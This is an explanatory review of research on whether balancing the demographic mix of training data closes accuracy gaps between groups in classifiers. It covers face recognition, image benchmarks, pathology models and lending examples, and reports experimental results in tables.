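By 2021 researchers had developed elaborate training methods for raising worst-group accuracy. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tested whether these methods did better than plain balancing on four standard benchmarks, two of which involve social groups. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the model decides whether a person has blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. In CivilComments, it decides whether an online comment is toxic, and the groups depend on whether the comment mentions an identity such as a religion or race. The other two benchmarks are Waterbirds, which has birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and MultiNLI, which has pairs of sentences that may contradict each other.

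Idrissi and colleagues compared ordinary training with balancing by class (the label alone), balancing by cell, and group DRO, a more complex method that keeps shifting weight towards whichever cell has the highest loss. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and repeated each run five times. These are the average worst-group accuracies, where each group is a cell.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
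|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Drop examples to equalize classes | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Sample classes equally often | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Drop examples to equalize cells | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Sample cells equally often | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

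Equalizing the cells raised the average by about five points, and group DRO added less than two more. Nearly all of that extra gain came from MultiNLI, where the misleading clue (words such as "no" and "never") appears in only a small part of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that full balancing was too blunt a remedy there. Dropping examples to equalize only the classes was worse than doing nothing, perhaps because it can discard some of the few examples in the smallest cell.

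Dropping works surprisingly well given how much data it discards. Equalizing the cells in CelebA leaves 4 × 1,387 = 5,548 pictures, or 3.4% of the training set, yet accuracy on the worst cell rose by six points. Each pass through the data took a median of 5 minutes, compared with 39 for group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying dropping first. They also question the advice to "just collect more data" when the aim is worst-group accuracy, though they admit that the benchmarks may be too easy.

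Dropping and reweighting can also produce different models from the same target mix. A large neural network can learn to classify every training example correctly, and once the loss on an example is close to zero, multiplying that loss by ten makes little difference. There is a proof of this for linear models whose classes can be perfectly separated. With unlimited training and no regularization (limits on how closely a model fits its training data, such as stopping early), the boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it, whatever their weights. Dropping examples can still move the boundary because it can change which ones are nearest. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weakly regularized models, the average fell by 12 points for sampling cells equally often and by 1.5 points for dropping.

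For every method in the comparison, the researchers also used group labels in the validation data to choose the settings and decide when to stop training. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Group labels were therefore more useful for picking a model than for training it. A developer who does not record group membership loses most of the benefit, even with a balanced training set.

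### Retraining only the last layer

Balancing a small set of examples can be enough. The last layer of a neural network combines the numbers in its internal representation, called features, into a decision. In last-layer retraining, the developer trains the whole network on the original data, freezes everything except the last layer, and trains a new last layer on held-out examples, which the network has not yet seen. In the best-known version, the held-out set has equal numbers of examples from each combination of group and class, so the developer needs group labels only for that set.

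Some researchers then found that last-layer retraining helped even when the held-out examples were as unbalanced as the rest, and called it a "free lunch". Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Their measurements did not support their first hypothesis, that networks squeeze the features of their training examples together in a way that favours the majority and that held-out examples escape this.

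They next varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 separately in each of the two training stages, keeping the amount of data in each stage constant. Retraining the last layer gave significant gains only when the held-out data were better balanced than the original training data, and it did harm when they were less balanced. A retrained model's worst-group accuracy was also close to that of a model trained from the start at the held-out ratio. The "free lunch" therefore came mostly from better-balanced held-out data. In one earlier experiment, for example, the held-out images came from a validation set that was better balanced than the training set.

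The results depended heavily on how the researchers balanced the data. When they trained whole networks with equal cells, repeating examples or reweighting the loss made worst-group accuracy collapse partway through training on CelebA and CivilComments. Reweighting also caused a collapse on MultiNLI, where Hill and colleagues think it gave too much weight to noisy minority examples. Dropping examples avoided these collapses, but somewhat lowered average accuracy when used to train the whole network. It was also consistently the best way to balance the held-out data on CelebA, however the researchers had balanced the first stage.

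Equal numbers were not always best. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the ratio approached 1:1. Hill and colleagues cite other work from 2025 in which the best mix for that dataset gave the majority more than an equal share.

### A balanced face dataset

Benchmarks like these divide people into four or six groups. Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (*Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, 2025) tried to balance 189 combinations of age, race and sex. To create their dataset, BalancedFace, they combined two public face collections, FairFace and UTKFace, added pictures from elsewhere to fill gaps such as infants and people over 70, and evened out the group sizes. They then trained the same network on each of the three collections to classify faces as male or female. The table shows the percentage of each group that the model classified correctly.

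| | UTKFace | FairFace | BalancedFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 83.0% | 79.2% | 78.5% |
| Black women | 55.0% | 65.0% | 72.1% |
| East Asian women | 88.2% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Indian women | 76.0% | 75.5% | 77.3% |
| Southeast Asian women | 86.5% | 80.7% | 79.0% |
| White men | 80.1% | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| Black men | 92.5% | 75.8% | 73.5% |
| East Asian men | 70.1% | 68.2% | 74.1% |
| Indian men | 89.0% | 76.1% | 78.0% |
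| Southeast Asian men | 65.0% | 70.3% | 71.5% |

Among women, the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-classified races was 33.2 percentage points when the model was trained on UTKFace, 19.5 with FairFace and 8.9 with BalancedFace. Of the 10.6-point improvement from FairFace to BalancedFace, 7.1 points came from higher accuracy for Black women and 3.5 from lower accuracy for East Asian women. Some groups lost more accuracy in the switch from UTKFace to BalancedFace. For Black men, it fell from 92.5% to 73.5%, mostly because the UTKFace model tended to classify Black people as male, which had raised its accuracy for Black men and lowered it for Black women.

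The age results were similarly mixed. For women aged 60 to 69, accuracy was 63.2% with BalancedFace, higher than with FairFace (57.9%) but lower than with UTKFace (68.0%). For boys aged 3 to 9, accuracy with BalancedFace was 54.8%, little better than guessing.

Bahiru and colleagues report that balancing slightly reduced overall accuracy. They argue that the drop is worth accepting because the other models' higher scores reflect their success with overrepresented groups. Averaging the ten rates in the table, without weighting by group size, gives 78.5% for UTKFace, 75.0% for FairFace and 76.1% for BalancedFace. On that measure, BalancedFace scores 1.1 points higher than FairFace but 2.4 points lower than UTKFace.

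The comparison has a serious weakness, however. Bahiru and colleagues split each collection into its own training, validation and test images. If they tested each model on images from its own collection, some of the differences in results may come from easier or harder test images. Testing all three models on the same images would separate the effect of balanced training from the effect of the test images.

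### Synthetic examples

Generating new examples rebalances a dataset without dropping or repeating data. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, worked out when this should help. They studied models that apply one rule to both groups and measured the equal opportunity gap, which is the difference between the groups' true positive rates.

In their analysis, imbalance lowers group B's true positive rate in two ways. One is unequal base rates. If few people in B repaid, the model sees few examples of what a successful applicant from B looks like, and the non-repayers around them pull their scores down. Ma and colleagues give an exact formula for what happens when a developer adds repayers to B until its base rate matches A's. For an applicant with features x, the odds of repayment are multiplied by

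1 + (OR − 1) × ω(x)

Here OR is the odds of repayment in group A divided by the odds in group B, and ω(x) is the share of group B among repayers with features x. In the 1,000-record example, OR is 1 / 0.25 = 4. If half of the repayers with an applicant's features belong to B, rebalancing multiplies the applicant's odds by 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. A score of 30% becomes 52%, so an applicant who was refused at a 50% threshold is approved. If none of those repayers belong to B, the score does not change.

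The other way is through unequal group sizes, which can matter even when base rates are equal. As with the single cutoff in the earlier lending example, where people in B are more likely to repay than people in A with the same features, a larger share of B in the data raises the score. The proofs require group B to be overrepresented among the repayers whose scores lie just below the threshold. Without that condition, balancing might add more approvals in A than in B. The guaranteed improvement also shrinks as the synthetic examples become less realistic.

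Ma and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data with 2,000 positives and 3,000 negatives in group A, and 1,000 positives and 3,000 negatives in group B. Averaged over 200 runs, the equal opportunity gap was 28.0 percentage points with the original data. Equalizing the four combinations of group and label reduced the gap to 23.6 points with reweighting and 21.4 with SMOTE. Accuracy rose from 61.9% to 73.5% with reweighting and 75.6% with SMOTE. But the test set was balanced in the same way, and they note that a model trained on the original mix may still be more accurate on people in their natural proportions.

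Most of the gap remained after full balancing. Balancing equalizes the number of examples in each cell, but the positive cases in one group can still differ from those in the other. Ma and colleagues therefore designed a procedure to find a better mix than exact balance. It tries adding synthetic examples to one cell at a time, checks the result on real data, and keeps the change that shrinks the gap most, as long as accuracy falls by no more than one percentage point. With SMOTE, this reduced the gap to 14.5 points at an accuracy of 75.3%.

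They also tested real records from COMPAS, the American risk-assessment program, predicting whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Equalizing the cells for men and women reduced the gap, and the adaptive procedure reduced it further. But when they also chose a separate threshold for each sex to limit the gap, full balancing sometimes gave worse predictions than the original data.

Another option is to edit existing records. *FairSHAP* (2025) describes a method that chooses which values to change by estimating how much each feature contributes to a prediction. Accuracy rose on three datasets, including COMPAS, and fell slightly on the others.

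### Removing the examples that do harm

Balancing treats all examples in a cell as interchangeable, although some may do far more harm than others. In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) try to find the harmful ones with a four-step method.

1. Estimate the influence of each training example on each validation example. A positive number means that including the training example makes the model more confident of the right answer, and a negative number means the opposite. Jain and colleagues calculate these numbers from 100 models, each trained on a random half of the data.
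2. Average the influences within each cell of the validation data. The result, τ(g, i), is the effect of training example i on cell g.
3. Combine the effects into one score for each training example, giving more weight to cells where the loss, ℓ(g), is high: score(i) = Σ e^ℓ(g) τ(g, i) / Σ e^ℓ(g).
4. Delete every example with a negative score and train a new model on the rest.

Suppose two cells have losses of 1.5 and 0.5, and so weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. An example that helps the cell with the lower loss by 2 and hurts the other by 1 has a score of 0.27 × 2 − 0.73 × 1 = −0.19, so the method deletes it even though it helps more than it hurts overall.

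Jain and colleagues tested their method on a model that classified people in celebrity photographs as young or old. They arranged the training data so that young women and old men outnumbered old women and young men by 40,000 to 10,000. Equalizing the four groups by dropping pictures would remove 30,000, while their method needed to remove only about 10,000. It raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 56.7% to 75.6%, compared with 68.5% for equalizing the groups. Sampling the groups equally often also reached 75.6%, but it requires group labels for the whole training set. The new method needs them only for the validation set, and a version that guesses the groups from patterns of influence reached 76.0% without any group labels.

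Many of the pictures with the worst scores had the wrong label. Some showed people with platinum blond hair whom the dataset apparently recorded as grey-haired. Part of the apparent imbalance problem on this task was therefore also a labelling problem, which changing the proportions of random examples would not have fixed.

Jain and colleagues also repeated the blond-hair test, and their results show how much the apparent benefit of balancing depends on the baseline. Dropping pictures to make the groups equal in size gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.3% in their experiment and 85.6% in Idrissi and colleagues' experiment. Ordinary training scored 45.9% and 79.7% respectively, so balancing appeared to add about 42 points for Jain and colleagues but about 6 for Idrissi and colleagues. Idrissi and colleagues had used group labels to select the best ordinary model, which probably explains much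 of the difference.

Deleting harmful examples works only if the developer then trains a new model. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested two shortcuts for removing the influence of examples from a trained network. In one, the researchers removed the unwanted examples and continued training for as long as the network had originally trained. On all three datasets, the misleading association remained about as strong as before.

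*Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (Wilson, Millard and colleagues, 2026) argues for smaller datasets mainly to save energy. It cites studies in which researchers removed 25–30% of ImageNet's training images without losing accuracy, and says that careful data selection can also reduce dataset bias.

### Models pretrained on web data

Many developers now start from a model that another company has trained on hundreds of millions of examples from the web. They can rebalance the few thousand examples they add, but usually only the company that built the model can change the original data and afford to repeat the training.

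Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind rebalanced the training data for their CLIP models with an algorithm that gave each image–caption pair a probability of staying in the dataset. The algorithm extends joint balance to many labels at once, one for each occupation on a list, and it removed only about 10% of the pairs.

They also tried breaking the links between gender and a list of proxies, such as "computer" and "briefcase". A model might still connect pilots with men because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. Balancing the proxies reduced the models' general tendency to favour "man" over "woman", but it made the link between gender and occupation harder to remove, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many constraints at once.

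Balancing also affected tasks unrelated to gender. The models became better at classifying images but worse at matching images with captions. The researchers traced this to the pairs the algorithm had removed, which disproportionately showed people. Most classification benchmarks contain few people, whereas more than 40% of the images in one matching benchmark show them.

These losses disappeared when the researchers used a newer model, SigLIP, and filtered out pairs whose captions fitted the images poorly. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% without balancing to 77.5% with it, and caption matching improved too. To measure bias, they had the model match an occupation to one of two random pictures, one of a man and one of a woman. For the most skewed occupation, balancing reduced the difference between how often the model chose the man and the woman from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on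 one set of photographs, from 38.2 to 33.7 on a second, and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a third. Between 72% and 88% of the original difference remained.

A developer who receives a finished model can train it further on balanced data, but this weakens the model's links between gender and occupation only gradually, so Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend balancing from the outset. Retraining only the last layer takes even less computation, but it can only reweight features the network already has. The BalancedFace experiment was similarly limited because Bahiru and colleagues froze a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained only new layers on top of it, so their balanced faces could not change the features the network extracted from each picture.

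## Does equal representation in training produce equal accuracy?

Equal representation usually does not produce equal accuracy. In most of the rebalancing experiments described so far, the gap between groups narrowed but did not close. Many of these experiments also changed the amount of data or the base rates as well as the mix of groups. A cleaner test is to train the same system on different mixtures while keeping the number of people and images fixed. Researchers have done this most often with face verification, deciding whether two photographs show the same person.

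Developers usually first train a face-verification network as a classifier, with each person in the training data as a separate category. Once the network can tell these people apart, they remove its last layer and use the remaining layers to represent each photograph, often as a list of 512 numbers. To compare two photographs, the system measures how similar their lists are and declares a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. It can match photographs of different people or fail to match two photographs of the same person, the two kinds of error that NIST counted.

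The mix of people in the training data is easy to vary because none of them appear in the test. Almost any collection of people will do for training, so a researcher can replace 1,000 men with 1,000 women without changing the task. The researcher also decides how many matching and non-matching pairs to test in each group, so base rates can be kept equal across groups. In a lending dataset, by contrast, adding people from one group can also change the share of people who repaid.

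### Varying the ratio of men to women

Face-verification systems tend to be less accurate for women, and many training collections contain more men. In *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020) tested whether this imbalance explains the gap by training a network from scratch on equal numbers of men and women, with equal numbers of images. The network was still less accurate for women.

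*How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer, 2020) tested five ratios of men to women in the training data, from all men to all women. It used two public collections of photographs and three loss functions, with the same architecture throughout. In the larger collection, each of the five training sets had about 22,500 people and 1.89 million images.

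The table gives the results for the most accurate combination, the larger training collection with combined margin loss. This loss pushes photographs of different people further apart than an ordinary classification loss does. The test photographs come from MORPH, a collection of mugshot-style pictures. Each figure is the percentage of same-person pairs the system accepted when it accepted only one in 100,000 pairs of different people.

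| Women in training data | White men | White women | Gap (points) | Black men | Black women | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.50 | 94.94 | 4.56 | 99.81 | 97.88 | 1.93 |
| 25% | 99.21 | 96.51 | 2.70 | 99.78 | 98.58 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 99.24 | 97.45 | 1.79 | 99.72 | 98.44 | 1.28 |
| 75% | 98.59 | 97.57 | 1.02 | 99.43 | 98.85 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 90.91 | 97.71 | −6.80 | 94.79 | 98.35 | −3.56 |

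For white faces, the gap between men's and women's accuracy was 1.79 points when the training data had equal numbers of each and 1.02 points when it had 75% women. The gap narrowed mostly because men's accuracy fell by 0.65 points, while women's rose by 0.12, and average accuracy dropped from 98.35% to 98.08%. Albiero and colleagues write in their abstract that the gap was smallest with more men than women, but their tables and conclusion give 75% women as the best ratio for this combination on all four sets of test photographs. In a separate experiment by Cherepanova and colleagues, the gap closed at about 90% women.

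Training on more women improved accuracy for women, but with diminishing returns. The system wrongly rejected 5.1% of white women's matching pairs when the training data included no women, 3.5% when it was a quarter women, 2.5% when it was half women and 2.3% when it was all women. Across all the collections, loss functions and test sets, men's accuracy was highest with all-male training in 20 of 24 comparisons, while women's was highest with all-female training in at most six.

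The first and last rows of the table also suggest that this gap does not arise mainly as in the earlier lending example, where a majority pulls a shared cutoff towards itself. Suppose a developer used the men-only model for men and the women-only model for women. Neither model would involve a trade-off between accuracy for men and accuracy for women, and each would have trained on twice as many people of the relevant sex as the 50:50 model. For white faces, the two accuracies would be 99.50% and 97.71%, again a gap of 1.79 points.

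Developers more often balance a collection by removing people from the larger group, and Albiero and colleagues tested that too. The larger collection had about 59,600 men and 22,500 women, so they removed some 37,000 men. The effect depended on the loss function. With softmax, an older and simpler loss, accuracy for white women rose from 83.1% to 88.4%, and even men's rose, from 91.6% to 95.0%. With combined margin, accuracy fell slightly, from 99.39% to 99.09% for women and from 99.81% to 99.65% for men. The share of women's matching pairs that the system wrongly rejected therefore rose by half, from 0.61% to 0.91%, and the gap between the sexes grew slightly.

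Discarding men from the training data helped most with softmax and the smaller collection, where accuracy for Black women rose from 70.1% to 84.8%. Testing only that combination would have made balancing look successful. With the better loss and the better collection, keeping the additional men improved accuracy for both sexes. But Albiero and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of settings, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

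*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review of work by the same research groups, reports that a newer version of the system trained on a different collection was more accurate overall but showed the same differences between demographic groups.

### Varying the racial mix

A training set can be unequal in many more ways with four groups than with two. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) trained models on 89 mixtures of the four categories in the BUPT-Balancedface dataset (African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian). Every mixture had 5,000 people with 18 images each. They tested the models on Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), which has 6,000 pairs of photographs for each category. Half the pairs match, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

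They measured bias as the variance of the four accuracies, which is the average squared distance from their mean. A variance of zero would mean the model was equally accurate for every group. These are some of the results for ArcFace, the strongest method they used.

| Training mixture | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of each | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 13.5 |
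| 30% African, 23.3% of each other group | 73.0% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 8.2 |
| 60% African, 13.3% of each other group | 76.0% | 72.1% | 80.7% | 75.8% | 76.1% | 9.5 |
| African only | 78.9% | 71.1% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 76.0% | 8.8 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5% | 70.2% | 72.1% | 70.4% | 71.0% | 0.6 |
| Asian only | 55.7% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 62.6% | 61.8% | 14.2 |
| Caucasian only | 66.5% | 73.1% | 84.2% | 76.9% | 75.2% | 40.9 |

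A model trained only on African faces had a lower variance than one trained on the equal mixture, so the equal mixture was not the fairest by this measure. The mixture with 60% African faces is more interesting for a developer because it also had a lower variance than the equal mixture and was at least as accurate for every group.

Training on 25% African and 75% Asian faces produced the lowest variance, but the resulting model was less accurate for all four groups than the one trained on the equal mixture. It came close to equality mainly because accuracy for Caucasian faces fell by almost nine points. This is an example of levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other.

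Leaving a group out of the training data altogether could greatly reduce accuracy for that group. After training on Asian faces only, accuracy for African faces was 55.7%, not much better than guessing. Replacing a quarter of the people in the training data with African people raised it to 71.5%. But training on a group's own faces did not always produce the highest accuracy for that group. In a separate experiment, Gwilliam and colleagues trained models on 7,000 people from one category at a time and averaged five runs. ArcFace recognized Asian faces with 71.8% accuracy after training on Asian faces, 75.0% after training on African faces and 76.4% after training on Caucasian faces.

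Gwilliam and colleagues also found that accuracy depends on how a developer adds data. They started with 2,500 people from each category and 10 images per person, then enlarged one category by 12,500 images. In all but one comparison, adding five images of each existing person improved accuracy more than adding 1,250 new people with 10 images each. Adding images of existing Caucasian people improved accuracy for African faces almost as much as for Caucasian faces. They conclude that balancing the data can contribute to balanced results but is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for them.

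Some of the differences between mixtures are probably noise. In one case, moving 83 of 5,000 people from the African to the Indian category changed the variance from 13.3 to 10.5. That makes the difference between 13.5 for the equal mixture and 8.2 for the mixture with 30% African faces less convincing. However, other mixtures with many African faces also did well, and Gwilliam and colleagues saw similar trends with a second method. The contrast with the Caucasian-only model is far too large to dismiss as noise.

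The training faces also came from a single collection, in which Asian and Indian faces tend to fill more of the picture than African and Caucasian faces do. They also tend to fill more of the picture than any group's faces in the test set. Training on more African faces may therefore be a good idea with this collection but not with another.

### What four categories can miss

Gwilliam and colleagues acknowledge that the four categories are crude. The collection assigns every image to one of them, regardless of how the person pictured identifies, and a set that is equal across the four categories can still be unequal within them.

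Yucer, Tektas and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Hidden Bias within Face Recognition via Racial Phenotypes*, looked at visible features instead. An annotator labelled the people in RFW by skin type, eyelids, nose, lips, hair type and hair colour, which gave 21 categories. The researchers compared a model trained on a racially unbalanced collection with one trained on BUPT-Balancedface, which has 7,000 people in each of four racial categories. The standard deviation of accuracy across the 21 categories was 2.44 points with the unbalanced training set and 2.06 with the balanced one.

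Some gaps were wider in the model with balanced training. It was 3.8 points more accurate for people with narrow noses than for people with wide noses, compared with a gap of 2.2 points in the other model. The gap between people with monolid eyes and everyone else was 4.0 points instead of 1.6. In both cases, accuracy for the lower-scoring group was slightly higher with balanced training, but the other group gained more. The two models also differed in architecture and loss function, so the training data may not explain all of the difference. Still, a model trained on a racially balanced dataset can have wide accuracy gaps between groups that the dataset's categories do not record.

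*Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) describes a way to score how strongly each image belongs to every ethnic group, instead of putting each person in one group. Its experiments with different sampling strategies indicate that a dataset can have the same number of people in each ethnic group and still not be balanced.

### Stronger face-recognition models

An accuracy of 75% is very low by current standards, and a pattern found in weak models might disappear in strong ones. In *Frequency Matters*, Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025) trained a better model on all 28,000 people in BUPT-Balancedface, and four other models that each left out one racial category. The model trained on all four categories had the highest average accuracy on RFW, at 93.98%. It was also trained on a third more images than the others, so its advantage may come partly from the amount of data.

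Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues (2026) compiled results for even stronger models in *DenseFace*. Nine models trained on BUPT-Balancedface averaged 94.7% to 96.8% accuracy on RFW, with standard deviations across the four groups of 0.49 to 0.94 points. Four models trained on much larger, unbalanced collections averaged 97.6% to 98.9%, with standard deviations of 0.34 to 0.67 points. Bultygov and colleagues conclude that models trained on large unbalanced datasets may be less biased.

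That conclusion depends on how one measures bias. In the most even of the nine models with balanced training, error rates ranged from 2.9% for the best-served group to 4.3% for the worst-served, a ratio of about 1.5. In the most even of the four models trained on large unbalanced collections, they ranged from 0.6% to 1.5%, a ratio of about 2.5. The second model is better for every group and has a smaller gap in percentage points, but its errors are proportionally less even across groups. Across all the models, the ratio between the highest and lowest error rates is likewise smaller with balanced training (1.4 to 1.9) than with the large unbalanced collections (2.3 to 4.2).

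These models also differ in architecture, loss function and amount of data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of balance. But it does show that a developer choosing between a small balanced collection and a huge unbalanced one may serve every group better with the unbalanced one. Bultygov and colleagues distrust accuracy on RFW as a measure of bias, partly because the test has no pairs from different racial groups. They prefer to fix one threshold for everyone and compare each group's rate of false matches.

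*SynthFaces* (2026) has results more favourable to balance. It describes a demographically balanced set of synthetic faces and compares models trained on it with models trained on other data. It divides the error rate of the worst-served racial group by that of the best-served group, so a ratio of 1 means perfect equality. At a strict threshold, the model trained on the balanced faces had an average ratio of 1.10 over five benchmarks, against 1.53 for Vec2Face, another source of synthetic faces. The balanced model had the lowest ratio on four of the five benchmarks.

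It was also less accurate overall, and a ratio of error rates tends to make a less accurate model look fairer. Error rates of 30% and 33% have a ratio of 1.1, while 1% and 2% have a ratio of 2, although the second system is better for both groups. Standard deviations tend to favor more accurate models instead, because they shrink as all the error rates approach zero. A fair comparison needs to report each group's error rate, so that readers can see which groups gained and which lost.

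Equal representation sometimes appears to be enough. According to *D3G* (2025), the creators of FairFace, a face collection balanced by race, gender and age, found that their classifier had balanced accuracy across those attributes. But when Bahiru and colleagues trained a different network on FairFace, the gap between racial groups was more than twice as wide as with their own BalancedFace. The same collection can therefore give less even results with one model than with another.

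### Classes of equal size but unequal difficulty

The problem also affects classifiers of animals and objects. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are standard collections of small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, such as cats and ships. Within each collection, every class has the same number of images. In *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling*, Pukowski and Osmani (2025) trained five networks on each collection and measured recall, the share of a class's images that a model labels correctly. On CIFAR-10, recall averaged 95% but was 89% for cats. On CIFAR-100, it was 95% for motorcycles and 51% for boys.

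Pukowski and Osmani attribute such gaps to hardness, meaning that some classes are harder to learn than others however many examples they have. In CIFAR-100, images of boys are easier to confuse with those of girls, men, women and babies than images of motorcycles are with those of any other class. Pukowski and Osmani propose deliberately making the class sizes unequal, in three steps.

1. Estimate how hard each image is. After every pass through the training data, they record how far the model's score for the right answer exceeds its score for the strongest wrong answer, then average this margin over all the passes. A small or negative margin means that the image is hard.
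2. Average the hardness of the images in each class, and set a target size for the class in proportion to the result.
3. Remove the easiest images from classes that are above their target, and add images to classes that are below it.

A developer can also move only part of the way towards the targets. If a class starts with n images and has a target of b, its new size is

n + α(b − n)

where α controls the strength of the change. Suppose three classes have 1,000 images each and their hardness is in the ratio 1:2:3. The targets are 500, 1,000 and 1,500 images. With α = 0.5, the new sizes are 750, 1,000 and 1,250.

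The effect depended on the source of the added images. Copying existing images, which adds no new information, and blending them with SMOTE both barely changed the results. Images from a generative model narrowed the gap in recall between the easy and hard classes from 4.3 to 2.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and from 16.5 to 13.8 on CIFAR-100. Overall accuracy rose slightly in most cases, so the gap did not narrow merely because recall fell on the easy classes. Choosing the hardest generated images instead of random ones nearly doubled the reduction in the gap.

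Even so, about two-thirds of the difference remained on CIFAR-10 and more than four-fifths on CIFAR-100. The experiments also concern the categories that a model predicts, whereas a social group usually cuts across those categories. A developer applying the method to social groups would first need to check the hard examples, since an image can seem hard only because it is mislabeled. Many of the most harmful images in Jain and colleagues' experiment on age were mislabeled.

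### Cancer diagnosis

A December 2025 study led by a team at Harvard Medical School found unequal accuracy between social groups even where the groups were similar in size. Caruso describes the study in *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*. The researchers tested four models that diagnose cancer from tissue images, using slides from many institutions and 20 types of cancer. They found disparities by patients' self-reported race, gender and age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. For example, the models had more trouble distinguishing subtypes of lung cancer in African American patients and in men, and subtypes of breast cancer in younger patients.

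The training data included fewer slides from some groups, and the researchers think this explains part of the problem. But the models sometimes did worse for one group even when sample sizes were comparable. Kun-Hsing Yu, the study's senior author, said the problem "turned out to be much deeper" than unequal numbers.

The researchers suggest two possible reasons. One is that some cancers are more common in certain groups, so two groups can have the same number of patients but very different numbers with a particular cancer, which is group balance without joint balance. Larrazabal and colleagues avoided this in their X-ray experiment by including the same number of images of each disease for men and women. The other possible reason is that the models detect signs of genetic mutations and use them to identify the type of cancer. If a mutation is less common in one group, those signs are less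 useful for diagnosing its members, however many of them are in the training data.

The researchers reduced the disparities without first making the training data representative. Their method, FAIR-Path, adds a training component that teaches the model to emphasize differences between types of cancer and play down differences between demographic groups. Caruso reports that it cut the disparities by about 88%. That figure measures the reduction in the gaps between groups, so it does not show how much diagnosis improved for the patients the original models had served worst.

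## Why can a gap remain after the data are balanced?

A gap can remain after the data are balanced if it comes from people being hard to classify from the available features, from how common an outcome is in the population, or from wrong labels. Balancing changes none of these, and the remedy depends on which one causes the gap.

### Some groups are harder to classify

Suppose many people in group B have irregular incomes that a credit record describes poorly. A lender could collect as many records from group B as from group A and still predict repayment less accurately for B. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) separates this problem from a shortage of examples by splitting each group's expected error rate into three parts.

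- Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the available features. If two applicants have identical records and only one of them repays, any rule will be wrong about the other.
- Bias, in the statistical sense, is the error that comes from a model's usual answer differing from the best rule's answer, as when a straight line has to fit a curve.
- Variance is the error that comes from the luck of the sample. If the developer trains the same model on a different 1,000 people, some of its answers will change.

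The gap between the groups combines the differences in all three:

gap = |(noise in A − noise in B) + (bias in A − bias in B) + (variance in A − variance in B)|

More examples reduce variance, and a more flexible model can reduce bias, but noise falls only if the developer measures something new about people. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between two groups, no model can have equal expected error rates for both unless the developer adds information or accepts more bias or variance than the best possible model would have.

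Suppose each group's error rate depends only on its own number of training examples, n. The rate is 5% + 1/√n for group A and 8% + 1/√n for group B. The 5% and 8% are floors, made up of noise and any model bias that more examples can't remove, and 1/√n is the variance.

| Examples from A | Examples from B | Error rate in A | Error rate in B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 400 | 6% | 13% | 7 |
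| 10,000 | 10,000 | 6% | 9% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 5.1% | 8.1% | 3 |
| 625 | 10,000 | 9% | 9% | 0 |

Increasing B's examples from 400 to 10,000 more than halves the gap in error rates. After that, adding equal numbers to both groups lowers both error rates slightly but leaves the gap at three points. Even unlimited examples from B alone would only bring its error rate down to 8%, still above A's 6%. With 10,000 examples from each group, the developer can equalize the error rates only by cutting A's examples to 625, which raises A's error rate to 9% without lowering B's.

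Chen and colleagues fitted curves of this kind to real data. In one test, a model used 32,561 census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The gap between men's and women's false negative rates shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 records to 10,000. They estimated that with unlimited records of the same kind, about four percentage points of that gap would remain, along with a gap of about eight points in false positive rates.

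They then looked for people about whom more information might improve the model's predictions. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women but only 16% of the high-earning men. In other occupations the figures were much closer, at 54% for women and 46% for men. The available features may predict managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, finer job categories might help more than extra records.

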